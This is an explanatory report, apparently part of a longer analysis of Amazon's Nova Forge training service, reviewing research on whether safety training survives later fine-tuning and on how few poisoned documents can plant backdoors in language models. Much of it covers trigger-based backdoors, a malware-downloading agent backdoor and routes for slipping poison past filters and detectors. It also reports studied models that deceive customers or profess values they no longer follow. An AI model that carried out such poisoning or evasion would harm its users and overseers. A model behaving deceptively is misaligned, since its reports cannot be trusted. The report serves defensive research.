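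### Flawed code and sales scripts

No published experiment shows that a real company archive causes emergent misalignment, so any comparison is an inference. Old source code is the closest match to the data used in the experiments, since most large codebases contain security flaws. But every answer in the experiments was insecure and was presented as an assistant's reply to a user. A company's repository mixes good code with bad, and continued pretraining treats it as raw text, with no user to deceive. Both differences should weaken the effect. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that any misalignment would appear mainly when the model was writing code, so a company should test its model with prompts that look like its own training data.

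Aggressive sales scripts are another candidate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches for electronics, used a panel of simulated customers to pick the winners, and trained the models on the winning pitches. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen3 8B. When the models were trained to write popular social media posts, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, while Llama's share fell. El and Zou looked for bad behaviour only on the task each model was trained for, so their results don't show whether a model trained to sell would also mislead people about anything else.

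## Mid-training experiments: whether safety taught early survives later training

Fine-tuning can erode refusals that a model learned at the end of its training. Safety taught earlier might last longer, and it is the only kind Amazon could build into an intermediate checkpoint before a Nova Forge customer's data are added. Four studies from 2026 tested whether early safety training lasts by adding safety material during pretraining or mid-training and then training the models on other data. All four used research models rather than a commercial service, and none of the later data came from a company's archive.

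### Texts about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text portrays AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some models also trained on synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a serious choice and chooses well, and others on versions in which it chooses badly.

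Each test question described a situation of this kind and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers generated synthetic texts to match 2,671 of the questions and held out another 1,503, for which they generated none.

They also varied the timing. Some models got the synthetic texts throughout training, about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Others got 500 million tokens of them, either during mid-training (the last 9% of training) or in a short extra run at the very end. That extra run had 1 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, and half of them repeated mid-training data. All the models then had the same post-training. This is how often they chose the bad action on the questions with matching texts, when told that they were an AI:

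| Synthetic texts | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AI behaves well | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaves well | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| AI behaves well | Very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| AI behaves badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaves badly | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| AI behaves badly | Very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

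Before post-training, the texts the model saw last had the largest effect, whether they made its choices better or worse. Adding half a billion tokens of safety data at the end, under 0.1% of all its training tokens, nearly eliminated the bad choices. The rate of bad choices on held-back questions fell from 39.6% to 0.6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. A provider could add safety data to a checkpoint it already has instead of pretraining a new model.

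This is less reassuring if the late data belong to a customer. The final run resembles a Nova Forge job, with half the mix made up of new text and half of the provider's earlier data. The bad texts in that run raised the rate of bad choices from 44.7% to 73.5%. Post-training on about 4 billion tokens of conversations, including safety examples, reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the model still chose badly 6.5 to 10.8 percentage points more often than one that had never trained on the synthetic texts.

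Most company data would have a much weaker effect, since maintenance logs and contracts rarely describe how an AI behaves, while Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 texts of each kind for every matching question. A film studio's script archive would be a closer match because some scripts portray murderous computers. Ordinary writing about AI seems to have a small effect. When the researchers removed most of it from the web text, the rate of bad choices before post-training fell from 44.7% to 30.9%.

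The good behaviour was fairly durable. The researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. This is one of the largest tests of later training on harmless data in the four studies, but it is much smaller than the tens of billions of tokens that AWS recommends for continued pretraining.

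Oddly, the model in the table that saw bad behaviour throughout training ended up better after post-training than the model with no synthetic texts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But they trained only one model of each kind, so the result could also be due to chance.

A two-option question is also a weak test of what a model would do as an agent with real tools. The synthetic texts closely followed the subjects of the test, and general stories about friendly AI companions helped much less. The good texts did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and they lowered general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests.

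### Safety mid-training

Zhao and colleagues studied a more familiar problem, harmful requests. They started from Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and collected about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them harmful. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote a short reference document covering the task, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It also wrote a reasoned answer. A larger model filtered out poor outputs, leaving about 200 million tokens for mid-training.

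The training was meant to teach safety and general problem-solving as one skill. A mathematics problem and a request for help stealing a password went through the same steps, but only the request ended in a refusal. This training cut the attack success rate from 25–34% to 5–8% before any fine-tuning, and general ability also improved.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 examples, three times over. The examples were all about safety, half about safety, or not about safety at all. These were the attack success rates afterwards:

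| Model | Safety mid-training | 100% safety examples | 50% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | No | 18.7% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Yes | 7.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 9.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 9.2% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 3.1% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

The two safety categories in AWS's sample Nova 2.0 text recipe make up 0.75% of the mix. That would be about 68 examples in a run of 9,000, so the 0% column is the best guide to what such a recipe might do. The models with safety mid-training did well in that column. But AWS hasn't disclosed whether its mid-trained checkpoints had comparable training, and if they didn't, the rows marked "No" apply.

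Even the 0% runs contained some safety material. Every prompt, in both training and testing, included an instruction that called the model "helpful and safe" and told it to consider the consequences of its answer. The reasoning in the general examples also covered consequences. A customer's question-and-answer pairs about pump repairs would contain no such reminders, so they would probably weaken the earlier safety training more than these runs did.

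Another comparison in the study suggests the same. When the base models without safety mid-training learned from general examples whose reasoning came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, their attack success rates rose to between 20.4% and 37.3%. The tasks were the same and the content was harmless, but the models had not written the reasoning themselves, just as they will not have written a customer's data. Models with safety mid-training did better when trained on Claude's examples, though they too did somewhat worse than when trained on their own examples.

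The effects of early safety data don't always last. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave the same base models about 1.3 billion tokens from *Alignment Pretraining*. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 4.5% after fine-tuning on safety examples alone and 18.0% after fine-tuning with no safety examples. This doesn't contradict Tice and colleagues' findings, because their texts were about deception and power-seeking rather than requests for weapons. A provider would need early data for each kind of behaviour it wants to keep.

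The stage of training mattered as well as the data. When the researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on the reasoned answers, attack success was 22.8%, no better than with their standard fine-tuning examples. When they used the same answers for mid-training, it was 7.5%. Mid-training teaches the model to predict every token, including the question, while fine-tuning here taught it to predict only the answer. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether this difference explains the gap.

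Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter models on 5,000 prompts, once with a mix that included safety prompts and once with general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the ordinary model's safety score by 13.2 points, but lowered the score of the model with safety mid-training by only 1.4. This is relevant to Forge customers whose reward functions score only the task.

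Too much safety data makes the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 9.7% of them when harmful prompts made up a quarter of the mid-training mix, and 88% when they made up all of it.

The main difficulty in applying these results to Nova Forge is the relative amount of early and late training. Zhao and colleagues followed 200 million tokens of mid-training with only 9,000 examples. If a customer continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens, the later stage would be the larger one, and the customer's text would produce far more weight updates than those 9,000 examples did.

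### Safety reflections in pretraining

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added safety notes to ordinary training text. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier inserted a note, called a safety reflection, that marked the passage as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identified the kind of harm. If the passage was unsafe, the text ended after the note. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this text and learned to produce safety reflections as part of its normal writing. Fine-tuning then taught it to check its own answers the same way.

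When asked to judge responses, the model that learned to write reflections in pretraining recognised 91.2% of the unsafe ones, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned only in post-training. In a batch of 1,000 unsafe responses, the first model would miss 88 and the second 196. The first model also raised slightly more false alarms. It was right 94.9% of the time when it called a response unsafe, compared with 97.8% for the second.

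Both models kept refusing harmful requests about equally well after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They differed when Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model that had learned reflections only in post-training soon stopped writing them. The other mostly kept writing them, and its attack success rate was 7%. The rate rose above 75% for a standard model and for SafeLM, whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pretraining text.

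Those results depended on the provider controlling both the later training and the deployed model. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the new data, and during use they added a marker that prompted the model to begin its response with a reflection. Without these two measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after training on the mathematics problems, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on the harmful data.

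A hosted service such as Nova Forge could apply both measures without any action by the customer. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own machines would have to choose to apply them, and someone trying to remove the safeguards wouldn't. Safety learned in pretraining still needed added protection to survive hostile fine-tuning, and some protection even when the fine-tuning data was mathematics.

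The method also addressed a problem that screening a customer's documents can't solve. A hospital's legitimate records on side effects could teach a model that a drug can cause heart failure. That knowledge is useful to a doctor, but the model may also answer someone who asks which drug would give another person heart failure. Li and colleagues tested this with tiny models that learned which drugs cause which effects in an invented medical world. After harmless fine-tuning, a model that had never seen such requests answered still complied with 43.2% of them. With reflections, the rate was 2.2%.

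The advantage in recognising unsafe text shrank as the models grew, and the largest tested had 4 billion parameters, so the advantage may be small in a commercial model. Li and colleagues added reflections throughout pretraining. They suggest that adding them only in a later portion might keep much of the benefit, which would be far more practical for a provider with finished checkpoints, but they haven't tested this.

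### The Dispatch task

The least encouraging study, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), also used the largest models, with up to 110 billion parameters. It used an invented world called Dispatch, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could be motivated either by a charter, which favours qualified crews who have had little recent work and never mentions price, or by profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew.

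The main experiment with GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, went like this:

1. Mid-train the model on 190 million tokens, combining documents about clerks who follow the charter with general text.
2. Teach it to follow ordinary instructions.
3. Fine-tune it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice.
4. Test it on assignments in which they lead to different choices.

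The model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, mid-trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both were fine-tuned on the same data, so their mid-training determined which motive they learned from it.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment cut the profit model's preference for cheap crews from 92% to 46%. This sensitivity to a few contrary examples also appeared in two smaller models and persisted across mid-training budgets of up to 1 billion tokens.

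It seems absurd that 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens, but the other 8,028 examples gave no evidence either way. A simple model of belief shows how little each of the 164 had to contribute. Let the odds be the chance that the clerk follows the charter divided by the chance that it follows profit. Each example multiplies the odds by *r*, so after *n* examples

new odds = old odds × *r*ⁿ.

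For an assignment that fits both motives, *r* = 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. A drop from 90% to 13% means the odds fall from 9 to about 0.15. With *n* = 164, that takes an *r* of about 0.975, so each conflicting example only has to lower the odds by about 2.5%. This arithmetic makes the result less mysterious, although neural networks don't literally calculate odds like this, and a clerk could also pick a crew that fits neither motive.

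Asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change in its decisions. After the conflicting examples, it could still recite the charter, and it endorsed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. But it now made the charter's choice less often as that choice cost more, whereas the original charter model had kept to the rules even when they were expensive.

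Baines and colleagues found two further weaknesses. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Although mid-training had covered all seven, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two just 53% of the time. That was better than the 19% it managed without charter documents, but too low to rely on for a safety rule. The benefit was smaller when the mid-training documents described those two clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

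The charter documents also had less effect with reinforcement learning. In a separate Gemma 4 model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when the researchers used reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of mid-training tended to disappear during reasoning training, but also an Anthropic study in which they could last through reinforcement learning.

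Dispatch is a single invented task, and the study used only Gemma and GLM models. Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance, though a fall from 90% to 13% is hard to explain that way. Baines and colleagues also expect the large AI companies to have better mid-training methods than the public ones the team copied.

### Why the results differ

The refusals that Zhao and colleagues trained survived later training, while the effect of Baines and colleagues' charter collapsed. One possible reason is that refusing to help with a bomb fits much of what a model has already learned about harm, whereas the charter was an arbitrary set of rules from a made-up world and competed with the familiar idea of saving money. Another is that a refusal is one recognisable type of answer, while a motive has to show up in choices that all look much alike.

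The later data probably matter more. Zhao and colleagues' general examples contained no harmful requests, so they never taught the model that complying was right. The closest equivalent in Dispatch is the fine-tuning in which both motives led to the same behavior. The charter's effect survived there too, so the two studies' results on neutral data are similar. Only Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted the earlier training, and those examples were of the same task they then tested.

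Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their model learned refusals, as Zhao and colleagues' models did, but without the provider's two measures it lost almost all of them when the later data contradicted them. A well-trained model might lose its refusals this way only if more than 2% of the later data contradicted them, but none of the studies tested refusals against so small a share.

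Most of a company's archive is probably neutral, but a small part may not be. Suppose a haulage firm has a rule against giving long journeys to tired drivers, and its records include a few hundred jobs in which a dispatcher broke the rule to save money. In the remaining jobs, the cheapest driver happened to be well rested. A model trained on those records could learn to put cost first, even if the firm's safety manual was also in the data. This is an inference from Dispatch, and raw records might have a weaker effect than examples written as questions and answers. The firm could check by giving the model decisions in which cost and the rule conflict, but it would learn very little from asking the model to explain the rule.

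### Copying safety from another model

Safety pretraining is expensive to repeat for every new model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to copy its benefits by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions. The student, an ordinary model, wrote answers to safety prompts, and the teacher, SafeLM, supplied its probabilities for each next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

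Fine-tuning on school mathematics then raised attack success by 5.00 percentage points for the student and 11.58 for a comparison model with ordinary safety post-training. The student also kept much more general ability than its teacher, scoring 48.2% on average against 27.4%. The method also worked with larger students from the Llama family, so a provider might be able to build one small, very safe model and use it as the teacher for several checkpoints. But the 5-point rise came from fine-tuning on harmless data. SafeLM failed badly when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful data, and there is no obvious reason its students would do better.

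### What a provider could do now

A provider could train the checkpoints it sells on safety data without pretraining them again. Tice and colleagues got a large effect from a final run of 1 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues mid-trained the 8-billion-parameter model in less than 14 hours on four workstation graphics cards, plus several days to generate the data. A commercial model would take more work, but still little compared with its original training. Every customer would then start with some protection, including those who accidentally leave the safety categories out of their recipe.

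The provider could also run its own safety training after the customer has finished. This can correct the effects of the customer's data on safety, and a provider that hosts the model could do it without reading the data. Thomson Reuters' model regained most of its lost safety in post-training, although the company did that training itself. Further safety training might weaken some of what the customer trained the model to do, so both sides would need to test the result. The provider would also have to repeat it whenever the customer trained the model again.

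Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between adding safety data in mid-training and adding it in fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 13.6% of the time with no safety data at either stage, 10.8% with safety data only in fine-tuning, 7.6% with it only in mid-training, and 5.5% with both. Early data alone beat late data alone at all three model sizes, and using both was best. The comparison was not quite fair because the early stage had far more data, and the experiment did not include training on a customer's archive between the two stages. Still, a provider that controls both stages has little reason to add safety data at only one.

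The late stage would work best if partly tailored to the customer. In Dispatch, models reliably followed the clauses that fine-tuning had demonstrated and often ignored the rest. In Tice and colleagues' models, post-training aimed at misuse did little to reduce deception and power-seeking. A provider's standard refusal training would probably do equally little to make a model follow the haulage firm's rule about tired drivers. The firm would have to tell the provider which of its rules are broken in its records, and supply examples of a dispatcher following those rules even when it costs money.

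## Poisoning experiments: how few documents can plant a hidden behaviour

In Dispatch, 164 contrary examples were enough to change how a model made its decisions. A company's records might contain such examples by accident, but someone could also put them there on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, and found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could supply.

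### 250 documents

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter for half of the models and half or double that amount for the rest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

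The experiments measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The same documents would make up these shares of a customer's corpus:

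| Customer's corpus | Poison's share of tokens | Chance that 1,000 randomly chosen documents include a poisoned one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.042% | 34% |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.0042% | 4.1% |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.00042% | 0.42% |

The last column assumes that the customer's documents are as long as the poisoned ones. If Amazon's data made up half of a Nova Forge mix, the poisoned documents' share of the whole would halve, but their number would stay the same.

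Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*),

where *n* is the total number of examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 20 among 100,000. A hundred times as much data would therefore require only three more poisoned examples. Other formulas might fit the same results about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

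They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Keeping the weights on OpenAI's own machines was not enough to prevent the attack.

However, the number of documents required can vary. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed.

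### From the experiment to a customer's run

The 250-document result comes from models trained from scratch, whereas a Nova Forge customer continues training an existing model. Souly and colleagues tested a closer case using Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each to switch from English to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor about equally fast, so a late checkpoint seems no harder to poison than an early one.

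But that test used batches made up entirely of poisoned text, and the backdoor worked well at every checkpoint only after four of them, or about 4,100 passages. Concentrating poison in a few batches makes each passage less effective, so an attacker who spread it out might need fewer passages. Still, the test doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to poison an existing checkpoint.

The size of each update could also matter. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison. At 20 million tokens per update, the top of AWS's recommended range, a customer training on 1 billion tokens without mixing would make only 50 updates. If the data included 250 poisoned documents, each update would contain about five. If Souly and colleagues are right, those documents might have less effect in that run than in a longer one with smaller updates.

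The learning rate affects how well poisoning works. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In Llama, poison at the end of a run with a falling learning rate had little effect. For a large run on a pre-trained checkpoint, AWS suggests a starting rate 100 times higher than the final one. Both poison and the customer's ordinary data would therefore have the most effect early in such a run.

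Several other differences from commercial training remain untested. Commercial models may be larger than 13 billion parameters and often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Company archives contain more repetition than the web, and nobody has published a test of poison in a mix of customer and provider data. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant, and it is of little use to most attackers. It is reasonable to conclude that a large archive doesn't protect a customer by diluting the poison, but not that 250 documents would compromise any commercial model.

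### What clean training removes

After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poison. In another run, it weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Training on clean data then stopped this much faster than it removed the backdoor itself, which would help an attacker because someone would be less likely to discover the backdoor by chance.

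Training directed at the planted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues showed the models German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%, and a similar exercise with Pythia cut it almost to zero. The examples didn't need to include the trigger, but the researchers had to know that the problem was unwanted German. A provider's refusal training might weaken a backdoor that unlocks instructions for a weapon, but would probably do nothing to one that makes a model approve a particular supplier's invoices.

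### Backdoors that survive post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary post-training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, making the models write gibberish, repeat confidential prompts, or favour a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the data, or about 1 million tokens, was poisoned.

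*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, and these survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text. Zhang and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would have access to a model after pretraining but before safety training. That doubt was fair in 2024, but it is weaker now because Nova Forge customers who start from an intermediate checkpoint add data at that point.

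*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that backdoors survive post-training. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

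One version had a rare string of symbols as its trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other used ordinary file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command:

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
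| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor appeared once the models were trained to follow instructions, since the untuned models hadn't yet been trained on the format of a request. Later preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect on it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

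Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked far better than demonstrations of an assistant obeying it. With the file-path trigger, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the demonstrations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the prose as a fact, which clean training never contradicts, but learns the demonstrations as a habit, which later examples overwrite. This is worrying for training on company archives, which are full of prose explaining what to do in particular situations.

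The same experiment also shows why 420,000 tokens may be too few for a more useful attack. At their lowest rate, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish before post-training in Souly and colleagues' experiment. After post-training, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each, though that figure comes from a single run with the weaker trigger.

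*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship with model size. The poison was web comments meant to make models prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model and the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction training, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

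The two results may differ because of the behaviours involved. General training has many chances to shift a preference between brands, which affects many ordinary answers, but clean training covers almost nothing that a rule about one kind of file path would affect. Neither study tested this explanation, and Graf and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to each answer rather than what the models did as agents. Hu and colleagues' result is the more relevant warning for a business planning to give a customised model access to its systems. But they didn't include mid-training, when many customers would add their data, and they say its effect on poison is unknown.

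A customer may also inherit a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding models that leaked passwords and other secrets whenever a trigger appeared. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmless examples of programming work. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left the rates at 20% and 8%, since a reward for fixing bugs does not penalise a backdoor that never appears during training.

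### Four ways into the data

Many company archives contain text written by outsiders, such as support tickets, reviews and logs that record whatever a user typed. On the open web, an outsider's chance of reaching the training data is small. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of web pages. Their text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and filtering kept 5.5% of those. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three:

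0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. If a company trained on an archive of every support ticket, the attacker would need to submit only 250 tickets. Support staff might notice a burst of strange tickets, but nobody may ever read an automated log. The provider would be even less likely to notice if it never looked at the archive.

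An employee could do more damage than a stranger submitting an anonymous ticket, because the employee has access to internal manuals and a good sense of what normal documents look like. But the colleagues who maintain those manuals have the best chance of noticing a false instruction, and the company may have an edit history showing who wrote each page.

The customer itself might poison the data. A shop could train its assistant to steer people towards its most profitable products, or a manufacturer could make a model play down a fault when an inspector asks about it. Anyone in the company who knows about the plan has little reason to report it. The provider could test the finished model, but would have to guess which questions to ask. Users, competitors or regulators might eventually see a pattern in the answers.

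Poison could also come from the provider, either in the data it mixes in or in the checkpoint it sells. Customers can set the percentages of Amazon's data categories, but only the provider can trace where the documents came from. But the same poison would probably reach many customers, so if one customer found it and told the provider, the provider could warn the rest.

### Tracing and filtering the documents

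The easiest defence is to record where each document came from and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages that accept anonymous text. A company could similarly leave customer messages out of a training run or check them more carefully. It could also limit how many documents any one author contributes. These measures don't require anyone to recognise poisoned documents, which is a great advantage when those documents look like ordinary prose. They do little against an employee who can edit trusted manuals, though the records would help investigators afterwards.

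Filters instead remove documents with suspicious content. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, a filter that removed more than 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left fewer than 100, and 100 were too few to plant the hidden behaviour. But an attacker who expects a filter can add more documents. If the filter catches 90% of them, adding 2,500 would still leave 250 in the data. This is why Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost everything.

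Filtering may fail even with a good description of the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect or change the data, some of which used knowledge of the exact attack and its target. It concludes that poisoned data can survive defences of this kind.

Searching an archive for a known trigger may find nothing, because the trigger may not be in the data. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor also worked on paths that weren't in the poisoned data, almost as well as on paths that were.

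Rewriting documents with another model helps against some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Thomson Reuters trained partly on synthetic rewrites of its own documents, so it may have gained some accidental protection against cruder attacks, but a false legal rule in clear English would probably have survived.

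### Searching the finished model

A defender can also compare the customised model with the checkpoint it started from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates how strongly the weight changes react to each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tuned version of a model tends to amplify some of the same tokens, so Khilar subtracts what is normal:

score = (token's value in the suspect model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

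One method for finding a backdoor's trigger scores tokens without running the suspect model. It requires no examples of poisoned data and can work with only five clean fine-tuned models for comparison. In tests on two small models, the highest-scoring token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by training the model to keep the score low. This requires control of the training, so an outsider who only writes support tickets couldn't do it. Khilar tested small models trained on an artificial task, and cites other work in which detecting poison from weights became much less accurate as models grew. The method also reveals only what changed after the starting checkpoint, so it can't find a backdoor that was already there. Even after the method finds a trigger, the backdoor can be hard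 to remove. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined, the attack still worked 97% of the time.

Microsoft's scanner instead starts by getting the model to repeat fragments of its training data, because poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It then looks for phrases that make the model's answers unusually predictable and dominate its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt influence the next token. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the hidden behaviour, which narrows the search.

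According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors in the poisoned models produced a fixed output. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty when the output varies, as with insecure code, and doesn't regard it as a complete defence.

A broad trigger can be harder to find than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's approach on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor.

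A wider comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably identified its backdoor. The searches tended to find ordinary jailbreaks instead. The related benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that some poisoned models score unusually low or high on truthfulness tests and become easier to jailbreak in general. Ordinary safety tests might therefore catch some attacks by accident, but Hu and colleagues' agents showed no such signs in tests of general ability.

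A clean result from any of these searches is weak evidence that a model is safe, but a positive result is more useful because the defender can test the suspected trigger.

### Starting again, and limiting what the model can do

If a company knows which documents are poisoned, the surest remedy is to remove them, return to the starting checkpoint and train again. This discards everything the model learned from the poison, whereas further training on clean data may leave some of it. Retraining can be expensive, but version records like those in Mistral's Forge show which models need it. Retraining from the same checkpoint can't help if the poison was in the provider's original training data.

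A company that suspects poison but can't find it could retrain without any text from outsiders, which would lose useful data, or use a more specialised form of cleaning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one such method, which trains a model to resist disturbances in its internal activations. In tests, this method improved the removal of backdoors even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. The analysis also warns against relying on ordinary safety fine-tuning to clean a model.

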